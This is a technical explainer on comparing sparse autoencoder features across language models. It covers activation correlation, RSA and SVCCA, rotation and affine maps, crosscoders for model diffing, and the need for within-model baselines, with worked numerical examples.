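### Pairing latents by their activations

Activations are easier to compare across models than directions. If both models use the same tokeniser, we can run the same text through them and correlate any latent in one SAE with any latent in the other, token by token.

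Bricken and colleagues found matching latents in two one-layer transformers, such as a pair for Arabic script. These are individual examples from very small models. They show that close counterparts can exist but not how common they are.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, measured this for whole dictionaries and for models with different architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. A transformer's attention looks back at earlier tokens directly, whereas Mamba reads the text in order and carries what it needs in a state of fixed size. Both models were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. The researchers trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then recorded every latent's activations on 1 million tokens and gave each Pythia latent $i$ the score

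$$\text{MPPC}_i = \max_j\, r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation and $j$ ranges over the latents of all 24 Mamba layers. MPPC stands for maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. The rule lets several Pythia latents share a counterpart, like maximum cosine within a model.

With almost 590,000 candidates, some would correlate with a given latent by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random SAEs of the same width and sparsity. They also ran two comparisons that should score higher than Pythia against Mamba. One matched Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and the other matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model:

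| Pythia latents compared with | Mean MPPC |
|---|---|
| Random SAEs | Less than 1% chance of exceeding 0.196 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs from another seed on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

More than 55% of the Pythia latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Single neurons matched much less closely, with a mean correlation of 0.291 and fewer than 15% above 0.4. So the two architectures have much more in common in their SAE latents than in their neurons.

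The best counterpart of a latent in Pythia's layer $l$ was usually near Mamba's layer $2l$, which is the same relative depth. The search covered all of Mamba's layers, so the method didn't favour this result. If the matches came only from word-level patterns that are visible at every depth, we wouldn't expect such a clear relationship between depths.

### Correlation without shared computation

A high correlation can still come mostly from the shared text. Any language model's activations encode the current token, at least in the early layers, and an SAE can devote a latent to each common token. Latents for the same token in two models correlate almost perfectly, even if the models otherwise differ. Wang and colleagues inspected their matches and found that those with correlations close to 1 were typically latents of this kind, which fire only on a particular word, prefix, letter or punctuation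 mark.

Correlations can also be high when two latents agree on the token and nothing else. Suppose latents in two models fire on the word "in", which makes up 2% of the text. On each occurrence the strength is 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently in the two models. Their Pearson correlation is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 2 \times 2 - 0.04^2}{0.02 \times 5 - 0.04^2} \approx 0.80$$

even though everything that distinguishes one "in" from another is unrelated. A real pair from the study resembles this. One latent fires on "in" when it indicates location, and its counterpart fires on "in" for either time or location. Their correlation is 0.682.

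We could separate the two sources of agreement by subtracting each latent's average activation on the current token, then correlating what remains. In the invented example, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0. A latent that fires on one word in any context would have little variation left to correlate, so a high remaining correlation would indicate that both models respond to the same context.

Random SAEs don't test this explanation well, because their latents don't learn to pick out single tokens. SAEs trained on the randomised models that Heap and colleagues recommend would be a harder baseline, because they could still share many single-token latents even though the models have learned nothing.

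A latent's complexity also affects its score. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of latents from 1 to 4, and simpler latents tended to have better matches in Mamba and in the other Pythia model. Two latents for the same abstract theme may activate most strongly on different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. Latents scoring below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The researchers couldn't identify any latent as specific to one architecture, because a low score might mean that the other model lacks the feature, that the feature is abstract, or that the latent is noise.

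The same study also examines computation directly. Both architectures perform induction, which means they predict B after a text of the form "A B … A". In a transformer, one attention head passes information about A to the position of B, and a second head uses it to find B when A appears again. Mamba has no attention heads, so to find the parts responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced selected internal values with values from an altered text and measured the effect on the prediction. Replacing the state in layer 17 had the largest effect. A short convolution in that layer, which mixes neighbouring positions, combines A and B and writes the result into the state one position after B.

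The two models use the same high-level strategy but different operations. Latents that fire on repeated text might still correlate strongly across the two models, because activation correlation compares only the results of a computation.

### Comparing the arrangement of latents

To test for weak universality, Lan and colleagues pair the latents and then use two measures to check whether the paired latents' decoder directions are arranged the same way in both models.

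Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the rank correlation between the pairwise distances $\|d_i - d_j\|$ in one dictionary and the corresponding distances $\|d'_{\pi(i)} - d'_{\pi(j)}\|$ in the other, where $\pi(i)$ is the counterpart of latent $i$. Rotating either dictionary doesn't change the distances within it, so the score stays the same.

In the toy dictionary from earlier, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the distances are 1.41 between latents 1 and 2, 0.89 between 1 and 3, and 0.63 between 2 and 3. A copy rotated by 90 degrees has the same distances, so its RSA score against the original is 1, even though the cosine between each latent and its true counterpart is 0. If we pair latent 1 with the counterpart of latent 3, and latent 3 with the counterpart of latent 1, the order of the distances reverses and the score is −1. RSA therefore depends on correct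 pairing, which is why Lan and colleagues first pair the latents by activation.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each set of paired directions to the main directions in which they vary. Let $U$ and $V$ hold the coordinates of the paired latents along these main directions, with one row per pair. SVCCA then finds the weights $a$ and $b$ for which the two weighted sums agree best:

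$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \text{corr}(U a,\; V b)$$

SVCCA finds pairs of linear combinations, one from each set of latents, that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages their correlations. It ignores stretching as well as rotation, so two sets can score 1 even if the angles between latents in one set differ from those in the other.

The main comparisons cover pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. Before scoring, Lan and colleagues remove latent pairs whose top tokens are mostly punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs that share no keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents share a counterpart. About 20% of the pairs usually remain, and nearly always between 10% and 30%. The results therefore describe the fifth of the dictionary where a shared meaning was already likely. The researchers intended this, since they expect subspaces to be similar but not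 whole spaces.

For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. Randomly shuffling the pairs gave baseline scores of 0.009 and 0.0004. Middle layers were generally the most similar, and the first layer of each model wasn't significantly similar to any layer of the other.

The shuffled baseline shows that the pairing matters, but with thousands of pairs, even a very weak resemblance would beat it. The baseline also doesn't show whether the resemblance comes from what the models learned, so Lan and colleagues added comparisons with a randomised Pythia-70m and between SAEs trained on the same model.

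They also scored groups of latents for related concepts. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, with a column added for comparison:

| Concept | Pairs (n) | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled pairs | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
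| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers, and it nearly matches the shuffled scores. This is surprising because SVCCA can search for the best combination of many directions. With 24 pairs and only five directions on each side, fitted correlations between unrelated sets would average about 0.4. The simplest explanation is that the reported scores depend on one main direction per dictionary.

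If so, a score of 0.83 for emotions means that the two models line up the 24 latents similarly along one dimension, a much weaker similarity than sharing the same arrangement. This would also explain why SVCCA is so much higher than RSA for the two Gemma models. RSA uses all the distances between latents, and its score of 0.195 indicates a real but weak resemblance. Reporting the score for each successive direction, with its own shuffled baseline, would show how far the agreement extends beyond one dimension.

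Even when latents pair well across models, the two dictionaries may arrange them differently. Lan and colleagues mention sets of pairs with a mean activation correlation of around 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03, an example of the gap between strong and weak universality in real data.

### Moving a dictionary into another model

Instead of comparing two dictionaries, researchers can learn a map between the models' activation spaces and carry one dictionary across. Suppose activations $x$ in model A and $y$ in model B on the same tokens satisfy

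$$y \approx M x + t, \qquad x \approx N y + s$$

where $M$ and $N$ are matrices and $t$ and $s$ are constant vectors. Each map is affine. An SAE on model A with decoder directions $d_i$, encoder rows $w_i$ and decoder bias $b_{dec}$ then becomes an SAE on model B:

$$\hat{y} = M\,b_{dec} + t + \sum_i f_i\, (M d_i), \qquad f_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (N y + s) + b_i\big)$$

where $b_i$ is the latent's encoder bias. Both maps are necessary because the encoder has to read model B's activations and the decoder has to write them. The models can have different dimensions. But if A has 512 dimensions and B has 768, the carried-over directions span at most 512 dimensions of B, and the dictionary can't describe variation in the other 256.

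Chen and colleagues carried over an SAE from a small language model in this way and used it as the starting point for training one on a larger model, which saved substantial compute. This is useful even if the dictionaries aren't unique. It doesn't show that an SAE trained from scratch on the larger model would have learned the same latents, because the starting point can steer training towards the dictionary it came from.

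The choice of map also determines what "the same arrangement" means. A rotation preserves angles, but an affine map can change them. For example, if $M$ triples the second coordinate, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become (1, 0) and (0.6, 2.4), and the cosine between them falls from 0.6 to 0.24. Success with a rotation is therefore stronger evidence of weak universality than success with an affine map.

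*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares the two kinds of map on separately trained models that each know one language. It maps an activation vector from one model to the other and checks whether the closest vector there is the correct counterpart:

| Map | Correct counterpart found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine | Lower than rotation | 0.439 |

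The affine map's error on the data used to fit it must be at least as low as the rotation's, because every rotation is also an affine map. But the affine map finds fewer correct counterparts, probably because stretching the space changes which vectors are neighbours. The rotation captures most of the relationship, though some error remains.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also finds that language models agree approximately up to a rotation. Its similarity score, which would be 1 for an exact rotation, is 0.77 between language models in late layers. The same procedure gives 0.40 when the word pairs are shuffled, so a fitted rotation can produce a sizeable score without any true correspondence. Neither paper uses SAEs, so their results apply to whole activation spaces and don't show whether individual latents match.

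### The claim that SAE features agree up to a rotation

McCann makes this claim for SAEs, using nine Pythia-70m models that differ in their seeds and a much smaller transformer trained on bracket sequences. For each pair of models, McCann fits the rotation

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \|X' O - X\|_F$$

where $X$ and $X'$ contain the two models' centred activations on the same tokens, and $O$ ranges over orthogonal matrices. This is called a Procrustes fit.

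The main results for Pythia-70m are:

| Measurement between models | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean highest cosine between decoder directions, middle layers | 0.91–0.93 |
| Variance explained by one model's SAE on another's activations | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| The same, after the fitted rotation | 0.85–0.99 |
| Correlation between a latent's activations in both models | 0.01–0.08 |
| The same, after the fitted rotation | 0.25–0.44 |

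*Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post on McCann's work, says that earlier studies reported decoder cosines of around 0.9 between models as evidence of shared features. Its sources include "Towards Monosemanticity" and the paper by Lan and colleagues. McCann concludes that decoder cosine had hidden a mismatch in the encoders, and that SAE features are universal up to a rotation that looks uniformly random.

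Bricken and colleagues compared their two transformers using activations and logit weights. Lan and colleagues paired latents by activation correlation and chose measures that ignore rotation because each model learns its own coordinates. Work in this area therefore already included the idea that comparisons between models must allow for rotation.

The high cosines are also hard to reconcile with the random rotation. McCann's SAEs on Pythia-70m have 4,096 latents, eight times the number of dimensions. If one model's directions were a randomly rotated version of the other's, the best cosines would be around 0.18, not 0.91.

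A shared initialization could explain both findings. If all the SAEs began with the same random decoder and it changed little during training, as the decoder in *Feature Lottery?* did, their decoders would resemble each other regardless of what the models had learned. The SAEs trained on only about 65,500 tokens (256 sequences of 256), which makes this explanation more plausible. Training the SAEs from different seeds would settle the question. If the shared initialization is responsible, the cosines should fall to around 0.18, and the contrast between matching decoders and mismatched encoders should disappear.

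The recovery in reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the small transformer, the SAE explained 98–99% of the variance in another model's activations after rotation, but it also explained 94–98% of the variance in random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE can therefore reconstruct almost anything with the right covariance, so a rotation that aligns the main directions of variance would restore most of the score even if the latents fired on unrelated inputs.

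The evidence that the rotation is uniformly random has a similar problem. McCann reports that its distance from the identity matrix, 31.99, matches the expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But for any rotation,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2n - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

so the match shows only that the trace is close to zero. McCann also compares the eigenvalues with those of random rotations and gets a p-value of about 1.000 in all 56 cases. If the test's assumptions held, the p-values for truly random rotations would spread evenly between 0 and 1. Eigenvalues of a random rotation are more evenly spaced than independent draws, so the test is too lenient here and would also pass many rotations that aren't random.

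The activation correlations are the most informative result because McCann runs one SAE on both models' activations, so differences between dictionaries can't lower the correlations. Rotation raises the share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer, but many latents still fire quite differently in the two models.

Part of this remaining gap may come from the encoder's threshold, since a small alignment error can switch a weak latent on or off. One could measure this effect by adding noise to the original model's activations, with the same covariance as the alignment error, and running the SAE again. Any drop in correlation beyond what the noise causes would be better evidence of a real difference between the models.

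### Matching spaces and matching latents

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two properties that studies of alignment often run together. Write $f$ and $f'$ for the encoders of SAEs on two models, $g'$ for the second SAE's decoder, and $x$ and $x'$ for the models' activations on the same input. The SAEs have

$$\text{translation if } g'(f(x)) \approx x', \qquad \text{concept consistency if } f(x) \approx f'(x')$$

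Translation requires the first model's code to be enough to reconstruct the second model's activation, while concept consistency requires the individual latents to agree. This distinction resembles the one between weak and strong universality, although translation can succeed without preserving angles.

If the decoders were one-to-one and reconstruction were perfect, each property would imply the other. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions isn't one-to-one, however, because several codes can give the same activation. Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether the implication holds approximately by training BatchTopK SAEs on three vision models (ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP) with different combinations of losses. Higher scores are better:

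| Training loss | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction and agreement of codes | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The zero in the first row is expected, since that loss does not put the latents of separate SAEs in the same order. The low consistency in the second row matters more, because training for translation does tie each latent to a decoder direction in both models. So good translation between two models does not show that their SAEs have the same latents.

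The researchers also showed people images that strongly activate a latent and asked which of two sets of images belonged to its counterpart in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for latents with good alignment scores as for latents from SAEs trained without any alignment loss, so the scores reflect similarities that people can see.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for both models from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Each latent has one activation but a separate decoder direction in each model:

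$$f = \sigma(W x + W' x' + b), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \hat{x}' = b'_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d'_i$$

The encoder adds contributions from both models before deciding which latents fire. The standard loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|x' - \hat{x}'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i\| + \|d'_i\|\big)$$

Researchers then compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder directions. Similar lengths suggest that both models share the latent, and a length near zero in one model suggests that it is exclusive to the other. This makes crosscoders attractive for studying fine-tuning, since latents exclusive to a chat model should show what it learned that its base model lacked.

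A crosscoder combines both models into one code, so its shared latents are partly a result of its design. Dhimoila and colleagues tested a crosscoder on the vision models. Concept consistency fell from 0.794 with the usual combined code to 0.000 when each encoder had to produce the code from its own model alone, and translation fell from 0.596 to 0.319. A latent could therefore appear in both models even though neither encoder could reliably detect it alone.

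Apparent differences between models can also be misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace two errors to the L1 penalty. Either error can make a latent look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too.

One error comes from shrinkage. Suppose that when a feature is present, it has strength 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. A latent with activation 1 reconstructs these with decoder lengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the loss is

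$$(0.4 - \alpha)^2 + (2 - \beta)^2 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta)$$

The best lengths are the true strengths minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1.5$. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the feature is also present in the base model at a fifth of its strength in the chat model. The base model's error contains what the latent fails to reconstruct.

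The other error comes from splitting a shared feature into two latents, one for each model. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$, and two exclusive latents that fire together incur $\lambda + \lambda = 2\lambda$. Both options also reconstruct the feature equally well, so they have the same loss.

If the feature's relative strength in the two models varies across inputs, the loss can even favour splitting it into two exclusive latents. A shared latent has one activation, so the ratio between its contributions to the two models is fixed. Suppose the strengths are (1, 1) on half of the inputs and (1, 3) on the rest. Two exclusive latents can fit both patterns, but one shared latent can't. Wang and colleagues raise the related concern that one concept may appear as two separate latents in a crosscoder because the two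 models respond more strongly to different examples of it.

Minder and colleagues propose latent scaling, which estimates how strongly each latent is present in each model without using decoder lengths. In the shrinkage example, accurate estimates would be 0.4 and 2, showing that the feature isn't exclusive. They tested crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the standard crosscoder was heavily affected by both errors.

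They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which greatly reduced the errors and revealed more latents that really were specific to the chat model. This should help in the examples above because BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so nothing pushes the 0.4 to zero. BatchTopK also counts active latents, and a shared latent takes up one place in the code where two exclusive latents would take up two.

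Another control would be to train a crosscoder on two copies of the same model, with a little independent noise added to each. Any latent that appeared exclusive to one copy would be a false positive. Counting these at several noise levels would show how many exclusive latents to expect from the method alone.

### The within-model reference level

All these comparisons use SAEs, and even SAEs trained on the same model differ in their latents. A latent without a counterpart in another model's SAE may therefore not reflect a real difference between the models.

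The results for Pythia and Mamba show how much this matters. Perfect agreement would give a mean correlation of 1, and the cross-architecture mean was 0.681, a shortfall of 0.319. We can divide it using the two reference comparisons:

| Change | Mean correlation | Further drop | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE seed only | 0.806 | 0.194 | 61% |
| New model seed as well | 0.725 | 0.081 | 25% |
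| New architecture as well | 0.681 | 0.044 | 14% |

More than half of the apparent difference of 0.319 between Pythia and Mamba appears even when only the SAE changes. Without the reference comparisons, someone could easily have attributed all of it to architecture. The division is approximate because the effects may not be additive. The Mamba search also had more layers to choose from than a search through Pythia's 12, which slightly favours Mamba.

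Averages can hide differences in individual latents, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted each latent's best correlation in the other Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The subtraction also controls for complexity, since an abstract latent should score lower in both comparisons. The difference was smaller than 0.05 in either direction for more than 60% of latents, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%.

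A reference level is only useful if it comes from the same procedure, rather than from another study, because agreement between seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE, its width, its sparsity and the amount of training. For example, Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, using a Gated SAE with 65,536 latents on one and a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768 on the other. Only 7% of the pairs passed the filters, and these had an SVCCA score of 0.3. This seems low for two models from the same family, but the SAEs differ in both type and width. Training both kinds of SAE on one of the models would show what score to expect when the model is the same.

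A match rate between SAEs trained on different models should also be compared with the reference level, the rate for SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. If SAEs on two different models shared 40% under an equally strict criterion, nearly all of the mismatch would have appeared with one model, so the result wouldn't show that 60% of the models' features differ.

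It would also be wrong to divide 40% by 42% and conclude that the models share 95% of their features. The latents that recur between seeds tend to be frequent and simple, and those are probably also the ones that different models share. The ratio is weak evidence about the latents that SAEs find only occasionally, which is where the models could differ most.

The most convincing evidence for a difference between models would come from stable latents. Researchers could train several SAEs on each model, select the latents that recur in nearly every SAE trained on one model, and look for them in all the SAEs trained on the other. If a latent appears in nine out of ten SAEs on the first model and in none on the second, its absence is unlikely to be due to chance. If it appears in only one out of ten on the first model, its absence from the second is almost no evidence of a difference.
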